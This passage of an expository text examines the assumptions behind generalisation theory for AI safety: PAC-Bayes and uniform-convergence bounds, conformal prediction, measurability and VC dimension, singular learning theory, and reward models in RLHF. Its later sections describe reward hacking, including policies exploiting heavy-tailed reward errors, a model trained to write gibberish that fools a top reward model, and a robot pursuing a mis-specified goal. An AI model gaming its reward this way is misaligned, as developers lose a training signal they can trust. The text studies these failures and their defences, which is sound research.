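with probability at least 1 − δ. For an update of 100 bits, with n = 10,000, k = 100 and δ = 0.01, this is about 7.1 percentage points. In four domains, the actual bounds were within 6 to 11 per cent of the students' measured accuracy.

These guarantees hold for billion-parameter models, but they cover the student, not the teacher. They also require the base model to be independent of the n prompts. The proof would not apply if the base model's web training data included some of those prompts, which is hard to rule out. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies PAC-Bayes to a different choice, the wording of a prompt, where informative weights matter because the number of possible prompts is enormous.

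A tighter bound also doesn't solve the problem of changing inputs. Zhu and colleagues can bound accuracy on a new distribution if they have labelled examples from it. If nobody used those examples to choose the model, the term for the model's description length drops out of the bound, and 10,000 examples give a margin of about 1.5 percentage points. Their work does not cover environments that shift between training and deployment.

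### Can uniform convergence explain deep learning?

The basic bound works by showing that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the training error is close to the true error for every hypothesis in H at once. Learning theorists, too, call this uniform convergence. As in Seidel's repair of Cauchy's theorem, one choice has to work for all cases.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained a five-layer network on handwritten digits, one example at a time. As the training set grew, the test error fell, but some bounds based on uniform convergence rose. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

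They then proved that uniform convergence fails for a simple linear classifier. Each input has a few useful coordinates and a very large number of random ones. Labels are +1 or −1, and the classifier's weights are the sum of every training input multiplied by its label. The table shows how much each part contributes towards the correct answer. The classifier is correct if the total is positive.

| Input | Useful part | Random part | Total |
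|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | near 0 | about 4 |
| Training example with its random part reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier is right on nearly all new examples but wrong on every example in the reversed training set. That reversed set has the same distribution as an ordinary training set, since the random coordinates are as likely to be positive as negative. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a fraction δ of possible training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, and each classifier has its own bad set. The resulting bound is at least 1 − ε even though the true error is at most ε, and restricting H to the classifiers that training produces doesn't help.

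Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a neural network trained to tell apart points on two spheres, with radii 1 and 1.1. It labelled new points well, but when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere, it mislabelled every one. The network therefore had a low average error despite making a mistake only 0.1 away from every training point.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still work indirectly. They compare the learned classifier with a surrogate, for example one with the noise removed. Uniform convergence holds for a set containing the surrogate, and a separate argument limits how much worse the real classifier can be. This answers the claim that uniform convergence has no part in an explanation, but the direct bound still fails. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022)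 adds that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning in general and still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter limit their result to two-sided bounds, which control the gap in both directions, though they argue that PAC-Bayes bounds also fail in their examples. They leave open whether explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, would make uniform convergence work.

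The dispute matters less for safety than it may seem, because testing a finished network on fresh data bounds its average error without relying on uniform convergence, and that bound has the same two exclusions.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a chosen probability. Suppose we want 90 per cent coverage:

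1. Set aside 99 labelled examples that the model did not train on.
2. Score each by how badly its true answer fits the model's prediction.
3. Find the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new input, include every answer whose score is no higher than that.

The proof requires the 100 examples, including the new one, to be exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability at least 90 per cent. This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model produces large sets. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than i.i.d. (cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent), but it still excludes steady drift and inputs that an attacker chooses.

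The 90 per cent is again an average. A method that always covers the true answer for 90 per cent of patients and never for the other 10 per cent meets the guarantee. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that many users want a prediction they can trust for a particular individual, but that an exact guarantee of this is impossible without assumptions about the distribution.

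When features vary continuously, no two patients are exactly alike. Whatever the data show about other patients, some distribution fits those data and gives this patient a completely different outcome. A method that must work for every distribution has to allow for all such outcomes. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), any method with this strict guarantee must therefore produce a prediction set too large to be informative.

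Weaker guarantees are possible. For example, a hospital could choose a few groups of patients in advance and calibrate separately for each, which would give 90 per cent coverage within every group. But each group needs enough examples, and a patient with a very rare condition may belong to a group too small to calibrate.

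## Regularity conditions in learning theory

Learning bounds for infinite sets of hypotheses need a condition called measurability, which textbooks often leave out. This condition excludes only cases that no computer could represent. Some classical results in statistics need non-singularity, a condition that looks just as technical but excludes almost every neural network.

### VC dimension

The basic PAC bound depends on ln|H|, so the bound is useless when the set H is infinite. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead measured the size of H by how many points it can label in every possible way. H shatters a set of points if, however we label them with 0s and 1s, some hypothesis in H gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

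Suppose each hypothesis labels the numbers in one interval 1 and all others 0. These hypotheses shatter any two points, because an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. They cannot shatter three, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The VC dimension is therefore 2.

| Hypotheses | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Intervals on a line | 2 |
| Unions of up to s intervals | 2s |
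| Half-planes | 3 |
| Upright rectangles in the plane | 4 |
| All finite unions of intervals | Infinite |

A consistent learner always returns a hypothesis from H that labels every training example correctly. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, proved that if H has VC dimension d and is "well behaved", and the true labels come from some hypothesis in H, then every consistent learner has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given

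max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

examples. In one of their illustrations, the task is to learn which heights and weights count as a "medium build", and the answer is a rectangle. With d = 4 and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula asks for about 33,000 examples, whatever the distribution of heights and weights. A learner that picks the smallest rectangle around the positive examples needs only about 2,400, but the larger number is enough for every consistent learner.

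### The step that needs measurability

The proof compares the training sample S, which has m examples, with an imaginary second sample T of the same size.

1. If a hypothesis fits S but has true error above ε, it will probably mislabel at least a fraction ε/2 of T. For large enough m, the probability of such a misleading S is therefore at most twice the probability that some hypothesis in H fits S and does this badly on T.
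2. On the 2m points together, H produces at most (2em/d)^d different labellings, where e is about 2.718. This is far fewer than the 2^(2m) conceivable ones.
3. A labelling causes trouble only if all its mistakes fall in T and none in S. When we split the points between S and T at random, this has probability at most 2^(−εm/2).
4. The probability of a misleading S is therefore at most 2(2em/d)^d × 2^(−εm/2), which shrinks to zero as m grows.

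Step 1 assumes that the event "some hypothesis in H fits S and does badly on T" has a probability. Probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets, and the standard axioms of mathematics imply that some sets are not measurable. Even if each hypothesis is measurable, an event that combines uncountably many of them may not be.

Blumer and colleagues call H well behaved if the events used in the proof are always measurable. This is lemma-incorporation, since the condition comes directly from the proof step that could fail. Later authors often left the condition unstated, making it a hidden lemma again. In *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, Krapp and Wirth (2024) found that published proofs of a more general version often assumed measurability tacitly, and they worked out which assumptions the argument needs. *From learnable objects to learnable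 random objects* (2025) cites two results without their measurability assumptions in the main text and supplies those assumptions in an appendix.

### An event with two probabilities

Blumer and colleagues also described a class that is not well behaved, but they had to assume the continuum hypothesis. This hypothesis states that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable, meaning that its members can be listed, or as large as the set of all real numbers. Mathematicians can neither prove nor refute it from the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC. If it is true, the numbers from 0 to 1 can be reordered so that each has only countably many others before it.

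*Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (Ben-David, 2015) explains how such an ordering breaks the proof. When x and y are picked at random from the interval, the event that x comes before y in the new order has no probability. For any fixed y, only countably many values of x come before it, and a countable set has probability 0, so the event should have probability 0. For any fixed x, all but countably many values of y come after it, so the event should have probability 1. If the event had a probability, both calculations would have to give it. When each sample contains one example, the event that x comes before y is the event in step 1.

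Pestov (2011), in *PAC learnability versus VC dimension*, pointed out that Martin's axiom is enough for the counterexample. This axiom follows from the continuum hypothesis but can also hold when that hypothesis is false. Pestov asked whether ZFC alone is enough.

### The counterexample in standard set theory

*A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues, 2026) gives a counterexample in ZFC, with proofs drafted with an AI model's help. It replaces the countable sets with null sets, which can be covered by intervals of arbitrarily small total length.

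1. **Count null sets.** Countably many null sets always have a null union. But the interval from 0 to 1 is a union of single points, so a large enough collection of null sets can have a union that is not null. Let κ be the smallest size of such a collection.
2. **Build a chain.** Take κ null sets whose union is not null, and queue them so that fewer than κ come before each one. At each place in the queue, choose a null set that contains the current set and every set chosen earlier. This is always possible, because fewer than κ null sets have a null union. The result is a growing chain of null sets whose union, Y, is not null.
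3. **Choose a distribution.** Enclose Y as tightly as possible in a measurable set G, and draw examples uniformly from G. Every set in the chain has probability 0, but every measurable set that contains Y has probability 1. Mathematicians express this by saying that Y has outer probability 1.
4. **Define the class.** The hypotheses are the sets in the chain, the empty set and the whole interval, and each labels its own members 1. Of any two hypotheses, one contains the other, so the class can't label x but not y with one hypothesis and y but not x with another. The VC dimension is 1.
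5. **Define the learner.** If no example has the label 1, return the empty set. If all the examples labelled 1 lie in Y, return the first set in the chain that contains them. Otherwise return the whole interval. This learner fits every sample. When the true hypothesis is a set in the chain, for instance, the learner's answer lies inside it and so never includes an example labelled 0.
6. **Make it fail.** Let the true hypothesis be the whole interval, so that every label is 1. Whenever all the examples lie in Y, the learner returns a set of probability 0, and its true error is 1. For every sample size, the samples that lie entirely in Y have outer probability 1.

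The set of failing samples may not have a probability, but if it does, that probability is 1. Blumer and colleagues allowed for such sets by requiring that the failures fit inside an event of probability at most δ, and the learner violates that requirement. Pestov's narrower definition admits only learners whose error is a measurable function of the sample. The construction does not guarantee that the new learner meets this condition, so it may not fully answer the question as Pestov posed it.

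Another learner may still succeed on the same class. For the older counterexample, Pestov found a successful learner that tries the whole interval first instead of last. When every label is 1, it returns the whole interval, which is correct in the case where the original learner failed. Pestov also proved that, under Martin's axiom, every class of finite VC dimension has some successful learner, provided its individual hypotheses are measurable. Campos and colleagues leave open whether ZFC alone proves that their class has one.

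### Why computers escape the problem

For a countable class, the event in step 1 of the proof is a union of countably many events, one for each hypothesis. If each of these is measurable, so is the union. A computer stores a hypothesis as a finite string of bits, and there are only countably many such strings, or finitely many if memory is limited. Digital inputs are also countable, so each hypothesis is measurable. The event in step 1 is therefore measurable for any class that a computer can represent.

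Most idealised classes with real-valued parameters are safe too. For example, there are uncountably many rectangles, but those with rational corners are countable and approximate all the others. Krapp and Wirth's theorem covers binary classifiers built from neural networks with common activation functions, including ReLU and the sigmoid. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) proves that a finite number of examples is enough for every fixed feedforward architecture made from standard parts, including transformers with a fixed sequence length. The paper concludes that this property is too common to help in choosing between architectures. The number of examples needed could also be impractically large.

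The usual measurability condition excludes slightly too much. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a project that checks these proofs in Lean, contains a class that violates this condition but satisfies a weaker one that is enough for the proof. This hardly matters in practice. No computer can store the chain of null sets, so an attacker cannot submit it to a real system and no training run can select it.

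### "Natural" hypothesis classes

The theorem that finite VC dimension guarantees learnability allows the learner to be any function, even one that no program can compute. Kattermann and Krapp (2026) note in *Recursively Enumerably Representable Classes and Computable Versions of the Fundamental Theorem* that this guarantee no longer holds if the learner must be a program.

A counterexample from 2020 uses a numbering of all the proofs and formulas of arithmetic. Whenever proof i proves formula j, the class contains a hypothesis that labels the numbers 2i and 2j + 1 with 1 and all other whole numbers with 0. No hypothesis has more than two 1s, so the VC dimension is at most 2. But no program that must return a member of the class can learn it. The labels may contain errors, so before fitting a 1 at 2j + 1, the program would in effect have to decide whether formula j has a proof, which no program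 can do for every formula.

In *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes*, Akbari and Harrison-Trainor (2024) call this class unnatural because it depends on an arbitrary numbering. They make the idea precise with oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions no ordinary program can. If every program in a statement can consult an oracle, and the oracle is made more and more powerful, the statement's truth value eventually settles unless the statement is very complicated. They treat a theorem that holds in this limit as a theorem about natural classes. In this sense, every learnable natural class whose hypotheses a program can list is also learnable by a program.

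This is a borderline case of monster-barring. "Natural" could easily have been defined as "without counterexamples", like Alpha's joke definition of a polyhedron, but the test comes from earlier work in logic, not from the theorem it supports. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor also report that, if a program need not be able to list the hypotheses, some natural classes are learnable, but not by any program that must return a member of the class. They describe these exceptions as less natural from the standpoint of learning theory, which is again a judgment of taste. The test also gives engineers little reassurance, because every programming language and file format involves an arbitrary numbering.

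### Models without a single best parameter

Non-singularity matters for the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians use to choose between models of different sizes. A model with d parameters assigns a probability to the data for each setting of those parameters. Averaging these probabilities over a prior distribution gives the marginal likelihood, a measure of how well the whole model explains the data. For n examples, the BIC approximates it by

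−log(marginal likelihood) ≈ (total loss at the best setting) + (d/2) log n

where log is the natural logarithm and lower values are better. The last term is a penalty for complexity. To derive it, suppose that the loss near the best setting looks like a bowl, curving upwards in every direction. With n examples, only settings within about 1/√n of the bottom in each direction fit well. They fill about n^(−d/2) of the parameter space, and the negative logarithm of this is (d/2) log n.

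The argument works only if there is a single best parameter setting and the Fisher information matrix, which describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction, is invertible. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if it meets both conditions and singular if it doesn't. Models with layers or hidden variables are generally singular. In a neural network, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function.

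A tiny example shows how much this changes the penalty. Consider the model

y = abx + noise

which is a network with two layers of one neuron each and no activation function. Suppose a and b can each be anything from −1 to 1, the noise has standard deviation 1, and x² averages 1. If the true product ab is zero, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by

K(a, b) = ½a²b²

The loss is lowest wherever the parameter a or b is zero, so the best settings form a cross instead of a single point. The loss has no curvature at the centre of the cross and curves in only one direction at other points on it. The Fisher information matrix is not invertible at any of these settings.

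With n examples, the settings that fit well are roughly those with |ab| below s = 1/√n. Their area is

4s(1 + log(1/s))

which, apart from constant factors, is about (log n)/√n for large n. Taking the negative logarithm gives a penalty of ½ log n − log log n. The BIC counts two parameters and charges log n.

| Examples | BIC penalty | Correct penalty, up to a bounded term |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
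| 10,000 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 4.3 |

With 10,000 examples, the BIC understates the model's marginal likelihood by a factor of about 900, again ignoring bounded terms. It could therefore lead us to reject a layered model that the data support. We could replace ab with a single parameter c, which would make the model regular and reduce the BIC penalty to ½ log n. This resembles monster-adjustment, but a large network can't be rewritten so simply.

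### Singular learning theory

Watanabe's singular learning theory finds the penalty without assuming a bowl. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that, near any best setting, a change of variables can turn K into a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) and so on, times a harmless positive factor. The change of variables also stretches volumes by a factor proportional to |u₁^h₁ u₂^h₂ …|. The learning coefficient λ is the smallest value of

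(hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ)

and m is the largest number of variables that share this value at one place. Watanabe's theorem gives the penalty as

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a random term that stays bounded in probability. In the example, K already has the right form, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both a and b. Therefore λ = ½ and m = 2, as the area calculation found. For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the BIC. As with the general formula for polyhedra, the old theorem is now a special case.

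The new theorem has conditions of its own:

- The examples are i.i.d. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, describe removing this condition as an open research direction.
- The parameters lie in a closed, bounded region with a suitable boundary, and the prior is smooth enough.
- The model's log-probabilities are analytic in the parameters, which means that a power series describes them near every point. ReLU has a corner at zero, so networks that use it generally fail this condition as stated.
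- Let f be the log of the ratio between the probability of an example under the best setting and under another setting. Near the best settings, the average of f must be at least some fixed positive multiple of the average of f².

Watanabe notes that the condition on f holds if the model is regular or can represent the true distribution exactly, but generally fails otherwise. A language model is singular and presumably cannot represent the distribution of human writing exactly, so the condition is in doubt for the models people most want to understand. A reader has to check whether the cases each condition excludes include real systems, because this one looks no more important than measurability when written down.

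### Tests on real networks

The learning coefficient depends on the unknown true distribution, so Watanabe proposed estimating the penalty by averaging the loss over parameters drawn from a modified posterior. According to *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019), the expected value of this estimate leaves out the log log n term. For the two-parameter example with 10,000 examples, the estimated penalty would average about 4.6 instead of 2.4, but this is still much closer than the BIC penalty.

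Training rarely reaches the best parameter setting overall, so in 2025 Lau and colleagues defined a local learning coefficient for whatever minimum a network has reached. They estimate it by sampling parameter settings near the trained ones. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that this kind of sampling is not guaranteed to converge. Their algorithm is exact but handles only models with two parameters whose K is equivalent to a polynomial. They used it to show that adding layers to some small networks with repeated weights lowers the learning coefficient, which makes the deeper network simpler in this sense. For three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds at singular points, where an earlier formula can be far off.

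*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reviews tests on larger networks. Changes in the estimated coefficient mark stages of learning in small transformers, and researchers have applied related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. But nobody had compared these estimates with an independently identified mechanism inside a large language model.

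Ji and colleagues studied 154 training checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model. They altered or removed the outputs of parts of the network to find which ones matter for predicting closing brackets, then measured the loss around each of 144 components. When a component's total curvature changed, its effect on the predictions tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, and the curvature is the ordinary Fisher information, which can be measured without singular learning theory.

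They also found that the usual sampling method, at its standard settings, moved each weight by several times the weight's own size, which changed the model's predictions. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, the results reflected only the prior. Existing estimates for large models may therefore provide little information about the parameters immediately around the trained ones.

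The theory could still help answer what a network learns when several solutions fit the data equally well, a question that doesn't arise when there is a single best parameter. *Patterning* (2026) explains that Bayesian learning then favours the solution with the smallest local learning coefficient. If two solutions have coefficients that differ by ½, then with 10,000 examples the posterior favours the one with the lower coefficient by roughly 100 to 1, ignoring smaller terms. However, developers train networks by gradient descent, which need not follow the Bayesian posterior. The favoured solution may also be the wrong one. In the lamp and button example, a lower coefficient for pressing buttons would make that goal more likely, even though the designers wanted light.

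## Reward models and the tails of their errors

A reward model can score typical responses accurately and still be a poor training target, because training favours whatever scores highest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human judgements, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and then train a chatbot to score well on that model.

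### From comparisons to a trained policy

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A language model, the base policy π₀, writes two responses to each prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model r to these choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden quality score and a person picks a over b with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))). A response that leads by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that leads by 3 wins 95 per cent.
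3. They train a new policy π to maximise

(average reward under π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where the sum runs over all possible responses y. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

People compared only responses that π₀ generated, so the reward model should be most reliable on responses like these. The hope is to guarantee that a small KL divergence from π₀ limits the harm from reward errors.

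### Large rewards at almost no divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this guarantee depends on how often extreme errors occur. They write the proxy reward as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. The error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate.

Suppose that under the base policy the chance that X exceeds t is 1/t², for every t above 1. X then exceeds a million about once in a trillion responses. Now let a new policy raise that chance to 1 in 100,000 and change nothing else about the relative probabilities. The divergence is

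10⁻⁵ log(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹²) + (1 − 10⁻⁵) log((1 − 10⁻⁵)/(1 − 10⁻¹²)) ≈ 0.00015 nats

When X exceeds a million, it averages two million, so the mean reward rises by about 2,000,000/100,000 = 20. With a threshold of a billion and a chance of 1 in 100 million, the mean still rises by 20, but the divergence falls to about 0.0000002 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, a policy can achieve any mean reward we name while keeping the divergence as close to zero as we like. If V is light-tailed, its average under these policies approaches a level no higher than the base policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

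If X were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.00015 nats could raise its mean by at most about 0.017. For light-tailed rewards, limiting the divergence also limits the gain, which shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

"Catastrophic" here means only that the optimisation achieves nothing, but the same arithmetic applies to real harm. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a trillion responses, a policy that causes one every 100,000 responses can be only 0.00015 nats away from it. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't rule out rare disasters, and neither does a small average error.

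The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together during training, which might let V grow too. They also note that a model with a limited context window has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The theorem therefore never strictly applies to a real language model, but the problem it describes can remain, because capping X at a billion would hardly change the example with a threshold of a million.

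### When the errors are harmless

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, optimising the proxy works. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each response's base probability by e^(U/β) and rescales. Since

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) × e^(X/β)

and X is independent of V, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. Training raises the true value just as it would if there were no errors.

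Suppose V and X are normal with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, respectively. The optimal policy has an average V of 1/β and an average X of 4/β. Four-fifths of the apparent improvement is error, but average V still grows without limit as β shrinks.

Independence is a strong condition, because it means that the size of the error is unrelated to the quality of the response. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice, and that some obvious ways to weaken it make the theorem false. In their counterexample, V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward model is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet if we keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, the average of V approaches 1 (the paper gives 0) as the threshold rises,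 instead of growing, because very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. If the noisy range ran from −3 to −2 instead, the average would approach −2, which is worse than not optimising.

In 2023, Gao and colleagues reported that true quality rose and then fell as they optimised against a reward model. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and true quality caused this, since the reward models in their own tests seemed to have light tails.

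### Looking for the tail

For those tests, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The reward model Starling 7B-alpha's scores for the chatbot's text looked roughly normally distributed. The distribution of its scores for random tokens was ambiguous, but consistent with light tails. The smaller of the two reward models gave random tokens roughly normally distributed scores.

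Random samples can miss the tail. In the example with 1/t² tails, the largest of 30,000 draws would be only a few hundred. The researchers therefore also used an optimiser to search for high-scoring sequences. The best one it found had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under the chatbot. Using it for 1 per cent of responses would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026, so in this case the KL penalty would have worked well.

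A stronger search found much larger errors. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce meaningless text that scores highly. The reward model ranked first on a public benchmark gave this text an average score of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for reference answers from GPT-5 and −3.4 for random token sequences. Random sampling would therefore not have revealed the problem.

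The experiment shows that a reward model can rank first on a benchmark of ordinary responses and still have enormous errors that an optimiser can find. It doesn't demonstrate catastrophic Goodhart, because the search had no KL penalty and an ordinary chatbot would hardly ever write such text.

### Bounded rewards and stronger penalties

The simplest repair is to bound the reward. If it always lies within a range of width B, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its average to B√(KL/2). At a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats, this is less than 1 per cent of B, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Bounding the reward has a drawback when extreme values matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if developers clipped its rewards.

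Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, leave the reward alone and replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. For an order α above 1, this is

D(π ‖ π₀) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ π(y)^α π₀(y)^(1−α)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders penalise large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily. In the worked example, the order-2 divergence is log(1 + 10⁻¹⁰/10⁻¹²) ≈ 4.6 nats, about 30,000 times the KL divergence. It stays at 4.6 nats when the threshold is a billion, so going further into the tail no longer reduces the divergence needed to achieve the gain.

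The type of limit also changes the optimal policy. Under a KL limit, a response's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Under an order-2 Rényi limit, it grows only in proportion to how far the reward exceeds a threshold, and responses below the threshold get zero probability.

Their theorem limits how much the proxy reward can rise at a given divergence, provided that

P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 e^(−(t/K)^θ)

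for some positive K and θ, where X is now the reward minus its average under the base policy. A θ of 2 means tails like those of a normal distribution, and a θ below 1 allows heavy tails. But 1/t² shrinks more slowly than any function of this form, so the theorem doesn't cover the example that motivates it.

For that example, an order of exactly 2 doesn't limit the average reward. The reward has infinite variance, so a policy that spreads its extra probability over many thresholds can reach any average reward within a fixed divergence. Orders above 2 do limit the average, by Hölder's inequality. The theorem's tail condition is therefore stricter than necessary, but some condition is unavoidable. Choosing a safe order also requires knowing something about the tail.

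The theorem also bounds the proxy reward, not the true value, so it doesn't show that responses improve. The bound allows the proxy to rise even at zero divergence, so it rules out unlimited increases but doesn't show that a small divergence has only a small effect.

In their experiments, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model, and used a stronger reward model's scores as a substitute for the true value. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each training score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. With a KL penalty, the stronger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they usually rose and levelled off.

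The pattern was similar in an experiment that trained a model to exploit a reward model with gibberish. This was a harsher test than ordinary training because the policy could produce gibberish without the usual KL penalty. In both experiments, part of the advantage may come from a stronger penalty, since the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence when α exceeds 1, and the experiments used the same β throughout. The stronger reward model may also have errors.

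### A proxy that no policy can exploit

We could look for a proxy that is safe however far the policy moves, instead of limiting how far it moves. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, improving the proxy score can never reduce the true reward.

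In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot must either clean each room or leave it, there are eight policies, and the proxy is unhackable. A policy that scores higher on the proxy leads by at least 1, and counting the kitchen can reduce that lead by at most 1, so the policy's true reward is never lower.

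This changes when policies can be random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90 per cent of the time. The proxy gives the first policy 1 and the second 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. We can picture the policies as points and each reward function as a slope over them. If two slopes point in different directions, some step goes up one and down the other. So if the set of policies contains a point from which small steps in every direction stay inside the set, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic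 policies doesn't help, because the smaller sets still contain such a point.

Their second theorem, which covers finite sets of policies, is more encouraging. It states that if at least two policies behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a hidden lemma in the proof, that the points representing the policies do not all lie on one line. Two points always do, so the simplest counterexample has two policies. If policy A has a higher true reward than policy B, any proxy that isn't constant must either rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent, or reverse them, which makes it hackable. The correction is an example of lemma-incorporation, since it adds the missing condition to the theorem.

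The same work defines a similar failure for world models, in which the policy that performs better in the model performs worse in reality. This failure is also essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and using a finite set doesn't guarantee that it can be avoided.

A computer can store only finitely many policies, so the finite theorem technically applies to every real network. But it guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and gives no reason to think that a reward model fitted to human choices is one.

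The impossibility result can also sound worse than it is, because Skalse and colleagues say that their definition may be too strict. Under it, a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. They give the example of a dishwashing robot whose proxy undervalues solving climate change, which hardly matters because the robot is very unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. They conclude that developers must restrict the policies or limit the optimisation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* limits the optimisation with an early-stopping rule that provably ends training before true reward starts to fall.

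### Coverage and the preference model

Huang and colleagues limit optimisation according to how well the comparison data cover a policy π. Their coverage coefficient is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over π's own responses. If π gives half its probability to a response that π₀ produces once in 1,000 times, the coefficient is about 250, but the KL divergence is only 2.8 nats. Reward errors can be large on responses that people rarely compared, and the KL penalty barely reflects this risk.

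Their method changes one line of a common training algorithm and in effect adds a penalty based on the coverage coefficient. They prove that the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Older methods have such guarantees only if the data cover every policy that training might consider. With no coverage, the coefficient is infinite, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

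The theorem also requires that the set of policies contain the best one under the new penalty, that rewards lie in a bounded range, and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The number of comparisons required contains a factor of e^(4R), where R is the width of the reward range. If R is 5, which means people prefer the best response to the worst 99.3 per cent of the time, this factor is about 485 million. The guarantee still holds in that case, but it is too loose to be useful. Huang and colleagues regard some exponential dependence on R as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

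According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), real choices deviate from that model in at least two ways. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. People also disagree, and pairwise comparisons alone cannot show which kinds of people produced the data.

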